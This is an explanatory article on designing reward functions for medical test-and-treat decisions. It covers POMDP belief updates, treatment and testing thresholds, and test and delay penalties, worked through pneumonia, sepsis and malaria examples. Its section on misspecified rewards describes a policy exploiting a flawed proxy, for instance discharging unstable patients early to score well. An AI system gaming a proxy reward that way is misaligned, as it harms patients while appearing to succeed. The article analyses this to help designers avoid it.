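# Reward design for medical decisions under uncertainty: penalties for tests and delay, and what happens when they are wrong

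## Choosing tests and treatments when the disease is hidden

Reward design for medical decisions means setting out in numbers what a computer system should aim for when it chooses a patient's tests and treatments one step at a time. A reward function gives points for a good outcome and takes them away for a blood test, an hour of delay, a missed disease or an unnecessary drug. Given a reward function and some knowledge of the disease, the system can work out a policy, a rule that gives the next step in every situation. Steimle and Denton, in *Markov Decision Processes for Screening and Treatment of Chronic Diseases*, review models that decide when a patient with HIV should start treatment, when a woman should have a mammogram, and when someone with liver failure should accept a donated organ. The HIV and liver decisions mostly avoid a problem that breast screening shares with nearly all diagnosis,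 which is that nobody can see the disease directly and the tests for it are sometimes wrong.

A fifty-year-old woman goes to her family doctor after nine days of coughing. In a large European study that included patients like her, 140 of 2,817 usable chest X-rays (5.0%) showed pneumonia (Bruyndonckx, Stuart and colleagues, 2021, *The Effect of Amoxicillin in Adult Patients Presenting to Primary Care*). So the doctor might start by putting her chance of pneumonia at one in twenty. The doctor can order a chest image, prescribe amoxicillin, or send her home and ask her to come back if she gets worse.

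An X-ray costs money, exposes the patient to some radiation, and usually gives a result only after the doctor has had to decide whether to prescribe. Amoxicillin shortens and eases the illness in patients whose X-ray shows pneumonia, but does little for coughing patients as a whole. *Adverse Effects of Amoxicillin for Acute Lower Respiratory Tract Infection* (Tandan, Vellinga and colleagues, 2017) compared 1,038 patients on the drug with 1,023 on placebo and found one extra patient with diarrhoea, nausea or a rash for every 24 who took it.

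Waiting without antibiotics does little harm to most people with a chest infection. *Antibiotic prescription strategies and adverse outcome for uncomplicated lower respiratory tract infections* (Little, Stuart and colleagues, 2017) followed 7,332 British patients who went home without a prescription. Within thirty days, 26 of them had gone into hospital or died, and about one in five had returned with symptoms that were new, worse or no better. But the patients sent home without a prescription were mostly those who looked least ill. For someone with bacterial pneumonia, the American Thoracic Society's guideline, *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), lists death among the risks of missed or late antibiotics. A doctor can weigh dollars, a rash and a small chance of death by judgement, but they have no common unit, so a program must be given a rate for trading one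 against another.

### The parts of the model

The usual mathematical form for a case like hers is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, introduces it with a similar patient, whose doctor can wait, order tests or go straight to a radical treatment such as surgery. The model has these parts:

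| Part | What it is | For the patient with the cough |
|---|---|---|
| States | The possible truths about the patient, which the decision-maker cannot see | Pneumonia, or an infection that will clear by itself |
| Actions | What the decision-maker can do at each step | Scan the chest, prescribe amoxicillin, wait two days |
| Observations | What comes back after an action | A positive or negative scan; after waiting, a higher or lower fever |
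| Transition probabilities | The chance of moving from one state to another under each action | Untreated pneumonia may worsen in two days; amoxicillin makes recovery likelier |
| Observation probabilities | The chance of each observation in each true state | A scan comes back positive in 90% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people without it |
| Reward function | A number for each action and outcome | Points for recovery, minus points for the scan, the side effects and the days of illness |
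| Discount factor (γ) | A number, usually just below 1, that shrinks rewards for each step they lie in the future | At 0.95 a day, a recovery in a week counts for about 70% of a recovery today |

A POMDP puts waiting, testing and treating in one list of actions. Amoxicillin changes the patient's condition, while a scan changes only what the doctor knows. A POMDP suits diagnosis because it can compare the two on one scale. The same structure fits other diseases with few changes. For instance, *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) includes a small cancer model whose states are healthy, in-situ cancer, invasive cancer and death, and whose actions are wait, test and treat.

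"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the patient got there. This assumption often fails in medicine when the states are too crude. A first heart attack raises the risk of another, as Steimle and Denton point out, so the modeller has to include in the state whether the patient has already had one.

Choosing a discount factor, γ, means making a medical assumption. *DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026), a framework for ordering laboratory tests, interprets the factor in two ways. The first is that an early correct treatment is worth more than a late one, and the second is that 1 − γ is the chance at each step that the diagnostic process ends because the patient does not come back. Under the second interpretation, a γ of 0.95 per day would mean losing one patient in twenty every day. The arithmetic is the same for both, but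 even a designer who copies the value from another project is making one of these assumptions.

### Updating the belief

Since the true state is hidden, the decision-maker works with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. The doctor starts with a 5% probability that the patient with the cough has pneumonia. Suppose the doctor scans her lungs with ultrasound, and the scan has a sensitivity of 90% (it comes back positive in 90% of people with the disease) and a specificity of 90% (negative in 90% of people without it).

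Picture 1,000 patients like her. Fifty have pneumonia, and 45 of those scan positive. Of the 950 without pneumonia, 95 scan positive as well. That makes 140 positive scans, of which 45 are right. Bayes' rule is the same count written as probabilities:

P(pneumonia | positive) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 32%

P(pneumonia | negative) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.005 / 0.86 ≈ 0.6%

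Even after a positive result from a fairly good test, she probably does not have pneumonia. The 95 false alarms outnumber the 45 true ones because far more of the patients were healthy than sick.

Both the scan's accuracy and the starting belief are uncertain. *Lung Ultrasonography Accuracy for Diagnosis of Adult Pneumonia*, a meta-analysis, puts the scan's sensitivity at 92% and its specificity at 94%, close to the 90% used here for each. The Thoracic Society's committee pooled eleven studies and got medians of 95% and 75%. With those figures, a positive scan raises a starting belief of 5% to only about 17%. The committee's studies covered only patients who also had a CT scan, an unusual group, and it warned against generalising from them. The starting belief depends on where the patient seeks care. According to *Developing a diagnosis calculator to estimate the probability of bacterial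 pneumonia*, doctors diagnose pneumonia in about 6% of adults who go to an outpatient clinic with a cough and in 10–12% of those who go to an emergency department with one. If the starting belief is 10% instead of 5%, a positive result from the 90/90 scan raises it to 50%.

The general rule has to allow for a disease that changes while the doctor waits. Write b(s) for the old belief in state s, T for the transition probabilities and Z for the observation probabilities. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

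b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum adjusts the old belief for how the disease may have changed in the meantime. Multiplying by Z then raises the probabilities of states that make the observation likely and lowers the others, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one again. The ultrasound example left out the sum because pneumonia does not change much in ten minutes.

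A policy can choose the best action from the current belief alone, without consulting the patient's whole chart, which grows with every visit. What happens next depends on the true state and the action, and the belief already contains everything the chart can reveal about the true state. Updating the belief also requires only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. If the woman has a positive scan and then a negative one, the estimated probability that she has the disease rises from 5% to 32% and then returns to exactly 5%, because the test is symmetrical. Under any plan, she then has the same prospects as an unscanned patient at 5%, so the same action is best for both.

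That holds only if the model describes the tests correctly. If a scar on her lung caused the false positive, a second scan will probably be falsely positive too, and treating the two results as independent evidence makes the doctor too confident. Allenbrand gives the same warning about two blood markers. Hauskrecht notes another exception, models in which observations arrive late. A common example is a blood culture that takes two days. Either the policy has to account for the pending result separately, or the modeller has to put "culture pending" into the state.

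Some newer systems only approximate a belief. *MedAction* (2026), which trains language models to order tests, uses the model's ranked list of candidate diagnoses as the approximation. The ranking doesn't include probabilities, so pneumonia can be first on the list at 30% or at 90%, even though the right action may differ.

### The reward and the value equation

Most reward functions for diagnosis fit one pattern:

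total reward = value of the outcome − test penalties − delay penalties

The value of the outcome depends on both the final action and the true state, so amoxicillin scores well for pneumonia and poorly for a cold. Each test ordered adds a penalty, and delay penalties make late treatment score worse than early treatment.

Actual systems often omit part of the reward or put it somewhere else. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (2025) defines the reward as the value of the final decision minus the total cost of the tests, with no separate term for time. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) combines diagnostic error with the cumulative cost of the tests, using a single weight, λ, to balance them. Allenbrand includes the wait for a result in the cost of the test. This is reasonable, but a designer who does this and also sets the discount factor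 below 1 to represent urgency penalizes the same delay twice.

All the terms in the reward need the same unit. One common choice is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how good the person's health is in it. Steimle and Denton report that modellers have often valued a QALY at $50,000 or $100,000, and that people argue about the figure. At $100,000 per QALY, the price of a $100 scan equals a thousandth of a QALY, or about nine hours of perfect health. At $50,000 it equals twice that, so the same scan is harder to justify for the same patient.

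A policy has to look further than the next reward, because the point of a test lies in what the doctor does afterwards. The value equation captures this. Let V(b) be the best expected total reward from belief b onwards:

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

The value of each action is the sum of two terms. The first is the immediate reward, averaged over the states the patient might be in. The second is the discounted value of the belief that follows, averaged over the observations that might come back. The best action is the one with the largest sum, and that sum is the value of the current belief. A test's immediate reward is the negative of its penalty, so any benefit from testing must come from the second term. A treatment that ends the episode has no second term.

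Allenbrand works through the case of a 71-year-old who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction of the body to infection. The doctor initially puts the probability of sepsis at 30%. Treating a patient with sepsis scores 100 and missing it scores 0. Leaving a patient without sepsis alone scores 100, and treating one scores 45. With no test, treatment has an expected value of 61.5 and observation 70, so the doctor should observe. A blood test for procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, carries a penalty of 3 points. A positive result raises the probability of sepsis to 61%, where treatment is best and worth 78.6. A negative result lowers it to 11%, where observation is best and worth 88.9. Weighted by how often each result occurs, less the 3 points, testing has an expected value of 82. This is higher than the 70 for observing without a test because the two results lead to different actions.

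### Solving a known model and learning from experience

When every probability and reward is known, the best policy can be computed, a task researchers call planning. The textbook method, value iteration, starts with any guess at V, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation to get a better guess, and repeats until the values stop changing. Because a belief can take infinitely many values, exact methods represent V as a collection of linear functions, which can grow very quickly. With three actions and two possible observations, one function can become 3 after one step, then 27, then 2,187, then more than 14 million. Programs can discard many of these as redundant, but Steimle and Denton still judge exact methods suitable only for small problems. Larger problems need approximations, such as solving the equation on a grid of beliefs.

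Reinforcement learning does not require anyone to write down the probabilities. The system tries actions in a simulator or goes through records of what doctors did, then uses the rewards that followed to estimate how good each action is in each situation. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* (2026) learns from records and uses the diagnosis of prostate cancer as its motivating example. Allenbrand favours a middle way, which is to estimate the probabilities from data first and then plan with the estimates. This separates the prediction from the value judgement, so a critic can dispute either one on its own.

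A system that learns from patient records can mistake the effects of being sicker for the effects of treatment. In the study of cough patients by Little and colleagues, 0.9% of patients who got antibiotics at once later went into hospital or died, against 0.3% of patients who got none. But doctors had prescribed antibiotics to the sicker patients, and 56% of the antibiotic group scored at least 5 out of 10 for severity, against 11% of the others. A learner that ignored this difference would conclude that antibiotics are dangerous. After the researchers adjusted for it, the risk ratio was 1.06, with a wide margin of error either way. Test records contain the same kind of hidden signal, because ordering a test is a clue to how worried the doctor was.

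Neither approach checks whether the reward function is right. A planner finds the best policy for whatever penalties it is given, even if they are wrong. A reinforcement learning system learns from the reward, so it gets no training signal to avoid tests or delays that the reward doesn't penalize. *CDPR* (2026), on cost-aware diagnosis, points out that when only the final diagnosis is rewarded, a short workup and a long one that reach the same correct answer score the same, so the reward doesn't favor the short one.

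### Three ways a reward can be wrong

The true objective is what the designers or patients want. The system trains on a proxy reward, which is a measurable stand-in for that objective. The reward is misspecified when the best policy for the proxy is a bad one by the true objective. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards and sorted the flaws into wrong weights, wrong quantities and too narrow a scope.

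A proxy has the wrong weights when it contains the right things in the wrong proportions. In the sepsis example, if no test is available and a missed case is scored at 0, the doctor should treat only when the probability of sepsis is above 35.5%, and so should observe the patient at 30%. If the true score for a missed case is −100, the threshold falls to about 22%, and that patient should get antibiotics at once. The mistake harms patients whose probability is between 22% and 35.5%. Patients at 5% or 80% get the same care under either score, so checking only clear-cut cases would never reveal the error.

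A reward uses the wrong quantity when it measures a stand-in for what people care about, which Pan and colleagues call ontological misspecification. Diagnostic accuracy is the obvious medical example. After a positive test for lactate, another blood marker, the belief that the patient has sepsis is 45%. A system that earns a point for each correct diagnosis should answer "no sepsis", since that is more likely to be right. But treatment is better by Allenbrand's original scores, at 69.6 against 55.3, because they penalize missing sepsis more than treating it needlessly. Rewarding a system for reducing uncertainty can also lead to needless tests. Once a positive procalcitonin test has raised the belief to 61%, a lactate test would move it to 75% if positive or 52% if negative. The doctor would treat in both cases, so the blood draw wouldn't help the patient, but the reward would still favor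 the test.

The line between a wrong weight and a wrong quantity is not sharp. Pan and colleagues ran a simulated COVID epidemic in which the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. They classified this as a wrong quantity, but one could equally call it a weight of zero. The distinction matters more for the repair, because a wrong weight needs a better number, while a wrong quantity requires measuring something else.

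A proxy's scope is too narrow when it measures the right thing over too little time or in too few people. Suppose a hospital's reward counts deaths and complications only until discharge. A patient who dies three days after going home then counts as a success, and a policy can increase its reward by discharging unstable patients sooner. The amoxicillin figures have a similar limit. Tandan and colleagues counted side effects only during the first week, which was sensible for their question, but a designer who treated their "one in 24" as the drug's full harm would set the penalty too low. That penalty would also omit antibiotic resistance, which the Thoracic Society's guideline lists among the harms of prescribing and which largely affects people other than the patient who took the pills. Longer follow-up can capture deaths after discharge, but to set a penalty for resistance, the designer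 needs an estimate from outside the patient's own record.

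## Mathematical analysis: how the test penalty decides who is tested

A wrong score for a missed case shifts only the probability above which the policy treats, while a wrong test penalty shifts both ends of the probability range in which the policy tests, in opposite directions. Setting the test penalty too high can therefore leave some patients with an untreated disease and give others a drug they don't need.

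The mathematics needs only school algebra. In 1975, two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out how likely a disease has to be before treatment makes sense. They added testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). According to Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, the 1975 model covers only cases where the patient either has one particular illness or doesn't, an effective treatment exists, and treating somebody without the illness does a limited amount of harm.

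### The treatment threshold

The woman with the cough has a 5% chance of pneumonia. Suppose missing pneumonia loses 100 points and giving antibiotics to someone without it loses 10. (A loss is a reward with its sign reversed, so smaller is better.) These round numbers keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of how bad either mistake is.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 10 |
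| Don't treat | 100 | 0 |

Each loss measures how much worse the patient does than under the best action for her true state. Treating pneumonia therefore has a loss of zero even though antibiotics can have side effects, and the 100 is already net of those side effects.

If the probability of pneumonia is p, treating loses 10(1 − p) on average and not treating loses 100p. The two are equal when

100p = 10(1 − p), so p = 10/110 ≈ 9.1%

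This is the treatment threshold. At 5%, treating would lose 9.5 points and not treating would lose 5, so without a test the doctor should send the woman home.

The treatment threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H the net harm of treating a healthy one. Here B/H is 10, so the threshold is one in eleven. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, instead start from the patient's probability of disease and calculate how many times worse under-treatment must be than over-treatment before treating makes sense. The ratio is 4 for a patient at 20% and 19 for the woman at 5%. They think doctors will find this easier than fixing every loss in advance.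 Someone designing a reward function can't work this way, because they must set the losses before the patient arrives.

The formula also fails if the same event enters both the probability and the loss. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider a patient who has had a blood clot and may need to stay on blood thinners. If "disease" means another clot, its probability already includes the outcome the drug prevents, so adding the clot as a loss counts it twice. They instead treat the diagnosis as certain and compare the risk of another clot with the drug's harm divided by the share of clots it prevents. Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots. If a bleed and a clot are equally bad, treatment makes sense once the risk of a clot passes 2.5%.

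### When a test has any value

Now the doctor can scan the woman's lungs with the ultrasound from the earlier example, which has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Leaving aside the test penalty, the value of information is the amount by which seeing the result before deciding lowers the expected loss. It is above zero only if at least one possible result would change what the doctor does.

The proof starts from the fact that the probability of disease after a test, averaged over the possible results, equals the probability before it. The woman has a 14% chance of a positive scan, which would raise her probability of disease to 32%, and an 86% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to 0.6%. Weighted by those chances, the two probabilities average 5%, which was her probability before the scan. This holds for any test because every sick person tests either positive or negative.

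The expected loss of a fixed action, such as 100p for not treating, is linear in p, so its average over several beliefs equals its value at the average belief. If the doctor will withhold antibiotics whatever the scan shows, the expected loss is therefore 5 points with or without the scan. When the same action is best after every result, the test has no value, and any penalty makes it a net loss.

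Suppose instead that a different action would be strictly better after one of the results. The doctor can switch to that action after that result and keep the original plan after the others. This lowers the loss for that result and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average loss falls and the test has value.

Allenbrand, who works for the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, restates this theory for blood tests in *DECIDE-Lab* and proves a more general form of the same condition. The article presents the condition as an established principle. Quest sells tests and so has an interest in how people value them, but the condition can justify refusing a test as well as ordering one. For example, a scan that is right nine times out of ten is worth nothing to a patient with a 1% probability of disease, because a positive result would raise the probability only to 8.3%, still below the 9.1% threshold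 for treatment. It is also worth nothing to a patient at 60%, because a negative result would lower the probability to 14% and the doctor would still treat.

The scan is useful for the woman at 5% because a positive result would lead the doctor to give her antibiotics. Among 1,000 patients like her, a doctor who follows the scan misses 5 cases and treats 95 people needlessly. The penalties total 500 + 950 = 1,450 points, or 1.45 per patient, compared with 5 per patient without the scan. The value of information is the difference, 3.55 points.

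This calculation assumes that the doctor acts on the result. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, note that in earlier studies health workers continued to treat for malaria after a negative test. If they would treat everybody whatever the result, testing only adds the penalty.

The analysis also assumes that the doctor has a single probability in mind. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) looks at doctors who work with a range of probabilities and guard against the worst case. Some tests widen that range whatever the result. After such a test, acting on the result is never better for these doctors than ignoring it, and for at least one result it is worse, even if there is no penalty for testing.

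### The two edges of the testing region

Let c be the test penalty. A doctor who scans everybody and follows the result misses 10% of the sick, treats 10% of the healthy, and pays c each time:

loss from testing = 100 × 0.1p + 10 × 0.1(1 − p) + c = 1 + 9p + c

At the lower edge of the testing region, testing and not treating lose the same amount:

100p = 1 + 9p + c, so p = (c + 1)/91

At the upper edge, testing and treating at once lose the same amount:

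10(1 − p) = 1 + 9p + c, so p = (9 − c)/19

Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, does the same algebra for any losses and any test. Write B for the loss from a missed disease, C for the loss from an unneeded treatment, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. The edges are then

lower edge = ((1 − Sp)C + c) / (Se·B + (1 − Sp)C)

upper edge = (Sp·C − c) / ((1 − Se)B + Sp·C)

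When the scan has no penalty, the testing region in the example runs from 1.1% to 47%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains that a single positive result at the lower edge, or a single negative result at the upper edge, just moves the probability to the treatment threshold. Any penalty narrows the region from both sides, and the edges meet at the treatment threshold of 9.1% when the penalty c is 80/11, or about 7.3. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) shows that the value of information is highest at this threshold, where the doctor has least reason to prefer one action over the other. In the example it peaks at 7.3 points, so a scan with a larger penalty isn't worth ordering for anybody.

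| Test penalty | Testing region | Per 1,000 patients at 5% | Per 1,000 patients at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% to 47% | 5 missed, 95 treated needlessly | 30 missed, 70 treated needlessly |
| 1 | 2.2% to 42% | 5 missed, 95 treated needlessly | 30 missed, 70 treated needlessly |
| 5 | 6.6% to 21% | 50 missed, none treated needlessly | None missed, 700 treated needlessly |
| Above 7.3 | None | 50 missed, none treated needlessly | None missed, 700 treated needlessly |

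These formulas treat the scan as either positive or negative, but many blood tests return a number. A doctor can then require a higher reading to treat a low-risk patient than to treat a high-risk one. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that using one cut-off for every patient undervalues such tests and makes the testing region too narrow. A designer who copies a single sensitivity and specificity from a published study could therefore end up with too little testing, even with the right penalty.

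### When the penalty is too high

Suppose the correct penalty for a scan is 1 point, but the designer sets it at 5. The woman at 5% and patients like her now fall below the testing region and go home without a scan. Missed cases among them rise from 5 to 50 per 1,000. Patients at 30% are now above the region, so they all get antibiotics without a scan, and needless treatments rise from 70 to 700 per 1,000.

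If scans are counted at their true penalty, the average loss rises from 2.45 to 5 points for patients at 5% risk and from 4.7 to 7 points for patients at 30% risk. In the 30% group, the number of missed cases falls from 30 to none. A hospital that audited only missed diagnoses in its high-risk patients would therefore conclude that the higher scan penalty had made care safer.

Each extra point of penalty raises the lower edge of the testing range by 1.1 percentage points and lowers the upper edge by 5.3. Which mistake dominates depends on the patients' risk. In a general practice, where most coughing patients are at low risk, too high a penalty will mainly cause missed disease. On a ward full of patients at 20% to 40%, it will mainly cause needless treatment. Patients at 1%, 10% or 80% get the same care under either penalty.

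A designer who notices the missed cases may try to prevent them by raising the loss for missing the disease. If that loss rises tenfold, to 1,000, and the test penalty stays at 5, the testing region runs from 0.7% to 3.7%. The woman at 5% then gets antibiotics without a scan, as does everyone like her, although 950 in every 1,000 of them don't have pneumonia. Allenbrand makes the same point about sepsis, where a heavier loss for missed cases can favour immediate treatment over more testing.

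Whether the policy tests a patient depends on the size of the test penalty relative to the other losses. Engineers often rescale rewards to make training more stable. If someone divides the losses in the example by ten, to 10 and 1, but leaves the test penalty at 1 by mistake, that penalty is equivalent to 10 on the old scale. This is above 7.3, so the policy never tests anybody.

Bisoffi and colleagues found that the testing region for malaria in rural Burkina Faso disappeared once they included real prices. A rapid test there cost €0.71, and in the rainy season malaria caused 25.1% of fevers in patients aged five and over. When the researchers counted only deaths, the testing region ran from 3% to 60.9%, so these patients should have had the test. The researchers then added the prices of the test and the standard drug and valued a death averted at €3,150. Under these assumptions, a test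 was worth using only if it cost €0.64 or less, so the €0.71 test was too expensive. The new treatment threshold was 52.5%, well above 25.1%, so these patients should have had neither the test nor the standard drug. With an older drug combination that cost €0.14 instead of €2, the threshold dropped to 10.3%, and the same patients should have had treatment without a test.

So a feverish adult could get a test, no care, or treatment without a test, depending on the prices used. The most influential price was the value of a life. The €3,150 came from a benchmark of $150 per year of life lost, while many of the models that Steimle and Denton review use $50,000 or more for a year in good health. At the study's lower value of €525 per death, the standard drug wasn't worth its price even for an adult who certainly had malaria, mainly because the value placed on a life was so low.

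Setting the penalty for a test too high has a similar effect on a trained system. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a penalty of 10 for a blood count, when other tests had penalties between 0 and 1, cut its use from 19.2% of cases to 2.5% and lowered diagnostic scores.

### When the penalty is too low

A penalty that is too low widens the testing region at both ends. If the designer sets the penalty for a scan at zero when it should be 1 point, the policy will scan patients with a 1.5% probability of disease, for whom the result is worth only about 0.4 points.

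A designer can easily make this mistake even after accounting correctly for the test itself, because much of the harm comes later. Allenbrand describes how a positive result on an antinuclear antibody test, which is used to look for autoimmune disease, leads to a series of further blood tests. In patients with vague symptoms and a very low chance of disease, the follow-up after false positives may do more harm than the testing does good.

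In the pneumonia example, suppose that each false positive also leads to a follow-up procedure that loses another 20 points, which the designer's figures leave out. The scan itself still loses 1 point. Among 1,000 patients with a 3% probability of pneumonia, scanning misses 3 cases and produces 97 false positives. The policy scans these patients because, by the designer's figures, scanning loses 2,270 points and sending everybody home loses 3,000. With the procedures included, scanning loses 4,210 points, so these patients would have done better without it. Scanning is actually the best choice only when the probability of pneumonia is between 4.3% and 35%.

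Raising the flat penalty from 1 to 3 would roughly correct the lower edge, but it would put the upper edge at 32%, which is too low. Higher-risk patients have fewer false positives, so they are less likely to have the procedures that follow, but a flat penalty is the same for everyone. It would be better to apply the 20 points to the false positive instead of to the scan order.

### Real costs and tuned penalties

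A test penalty can represent a real harm or expense to the patient or the hospital. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* mentions invasiveness, psychological strain, money and harm from delay. Blood loss and radiation also count. Böttcher and Felder measure the health loss in QALYs and add the monetary cost. People can argue about each item, but each is measurable in principle.

Other penalties have no such basis. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* starts from the concern that a substantial share of medical testing may be redundant. A designer with that concern might raise the penalty until the policy orders, say, 30% fewer tests. The resulting penalty depends on the target and the mix of patients in the training data, and doesn't measure how a scan affects patients. If the correct penalty for a scan is 1 point and the tuned penalty is 5, each withheld scan is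 counted as saving 5 points, 4 more than it actually saves.

A penalty of 5 can be correct when scanners are scarce. Suppose each scan takes a slot from another patient who would have gained 4 points from it. The penalty should include that loss, which brings it to 5. It then reserves the scanners for patients between 6.6% and 21%, who gain the most from them. In a hospital with idle scanners, the same penalty only does harm. A designer therefore has to know why the penalty is 5, and should lower it when the hospital buys another scanner.

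Adding up a separate penalty for each test can also overstate the burden of testing. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich (2005), in *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies*, point out that several blood tests ordered together cost much less than the same tests ordered one at a time. A second test on the same blood sample also adds little pain or delay, but a fixed penalty per test counts the needle stick twice.

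A uniform penalty also does little to correct bad judgement about risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used an algorithm to predict which patients were having a heart attack and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions to test. Doctors tested patients whose risk was predictably low, with no benefit, and failed to test others whose risk was predictably high. A higher penalty would discourage some of the wasted tests, but it would not help the high-risk patients who already go untested, and could add to their number. Better estimates of risk would help both groups.

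### Several diseases and repeated tests

A coughing patient might have pneumonia, a clot in the lung or a viral infection, and the doctor might give antibiotics, a blood thinner or neither. With more than one possible disease, the doctor's belief is a point in a triangle, representing three probabilities that add up to one, instead of a point on a line from "healthy" to "sick". Each of the three options is best in one part of the triangle. Allenbrand shows that the action-changing condition carries over: a test has value if some result moves the point from one part to another. A test that separates pneumonia from a virus may be useless for a patient whose doctor is choosing between antibiotics and a blood thinner. If the penalty for a test that would help with that choice is too high, the patient gets whichever treatment looks best at the moment, which may be for the wrong disease.

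The number of values the designer must set also grows quickly with the number of diseases. Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich assign a separate loss to each pairing of a diagnosis with a true disease. With ten diseases there are 90 possible misdiagnoses, so the designer needs 90 losses as well as a penalty for each test. The exact values hardly matter when the test penalties are very small or very large compared with the losses for misdiagnosis. If they are very small, the best policy is to run every test, and if they are very large, it is to run none and diagnose based on how common each disease is. The problem is hardest when the penalties and losses are of similar size.

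*Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) gives a rule for repeated tests: order another one only if it would reduce the expected loss by more than its penalty. A positive scan raises the woman's probability of disease from 5% to 32%, which is still inside the testing region when the penalty is 1. Treating her now would lose 6.8 points on average. A second scan with independent errors would reduce that to 4.9, including the scan's penalty, so the doctor should scan again before prescribing.

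The option of a second scan also makes the first one more valuable. For a patient at 2%, a single scan loses 2.18 points on average and sending the patient home loses 2, so the scan doesn't seem worth it. But if the doctor scans again after a positive result and treats only when both are positive, the loss falls to 1.59. At 50%, treating at once loses 5 points and a single scan loses 6.5, while scanning again after a negative result loses 2.95. With up to two scans, testing is worthwhile between 1.5% and 75%, compared with 2.2% to 42% for one. A policy that looks only one test ahead will therefore test too little, much as if the penalty were too high. On five diagnostic data sets, Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich found that methods that search through whole sequences of tests mostly produced better policies than greedy methods.

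Penalties also affect the order of testing. Böttcher and Felder consider a rule under which the doctor treats only if two different tests are both positive. The order doesn't affect who gets treated, but it changes how often the second test is necessary. Suppose two tests each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and their penalties are 1 and 3 points. At 5% risk, the average penalty per patient is 1.42 points if the doctor starts with the lower-penalty test and 3.14 if the doctor starts with the other.

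Starting with the test that has the smaller penalty isn't always right, though. In Allenbrand's sepsis example, the penalty is 1.5 points for lactate and 3 for procalcitonin. Procalcitonin is worth ordering whether the lactate result is positive or negative, so ordering lactate first only adds 1.5 points to the total penalty.

If a repeat scan always repeats the first scan's error, all of these gains disappear and the testing region shrinks back to 2.2–42%. Allenbrand advises using patients' records to estimate how the second result depends on the first.

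## Mathematical analysis: three ways to charge for delay

So far in the pneumonia example, the scan has given its result immediately. Now suppose the scanner isn't free until tomorrow. A patient with pneumonia may get worse overnight, while a patient with a cold loses little by waiting, and nobody yet knows which illness the woman with the cough has. A reward function can penalize the wait in three main ways, each based on a different assumption about which patients are harmed by waiting.

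| Method | Score if the decision comes after n steps | Who is harmed by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Step penalty, d | Final score − d × n | Everybody, by the same amount per step |
| Discount factor, γ | γⁿ × final score | Everybody, in proportion to the score still to come |
| Deadline risk, h per step | The final score with probability (1 − h)ⁿ; otherwise a separate loss for deteriorating | Patients who may deteriorate, in proportion to their risk |

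### A fixed penalty for each step

With a test penalty of 1 point and no wait, scanning loses 2 + 9p on average, where p is the probability of pneumonia. Suppose a day's wait loses another 10 points if the patient has pneumonia and nothing if she doesn't. Scanning then loses

1 + 9p + 1 + 10p = 2 + 19p

Not treating still loses 100p and treating at once still loses 10(1 − p), so the edges of the testing region are

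100p = 2 + 19p, so p = 2/81 ≈ 2.5%

10(1 − p) = 2 + 19p, so p = 8/29 ≈ 27.6%

Without the wait, the region ran from 2.2% to 42%. The lower edge hardly moves, because very few patients there have pneumonia that could get worse. The upper edge falls to 27.6%. Patients between 27.6% and 42% should instead get antibiotics today, because a day's wait would harm too many of them.

A designer who wants a single delay penalty for all patients might take a typical ward patient at 30% risk, work out an average harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, and add that to every scan. Scanning then loses 5 + 9p, and the testing region runs from 5.5% to 26.3%. The woman at 5% falls just below that region, so she goes home without a scan. But the average harm from waiting for patients at her risk is half a point, so scanning them would lose 2.95 points, while sending them home loses 5.

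The patient at 30%, whose case supplied the figure, gets antibiotics at once under either version, so checking the policy on that patient would not reveal the mistake. Setting the flat penalty at 0.5, the right figure for the woman, causes errors at the upper end of the scanning range instead. The upper edge rises to 39.5%, so patients at 35% wait a day for a scan when they should have started treatment.

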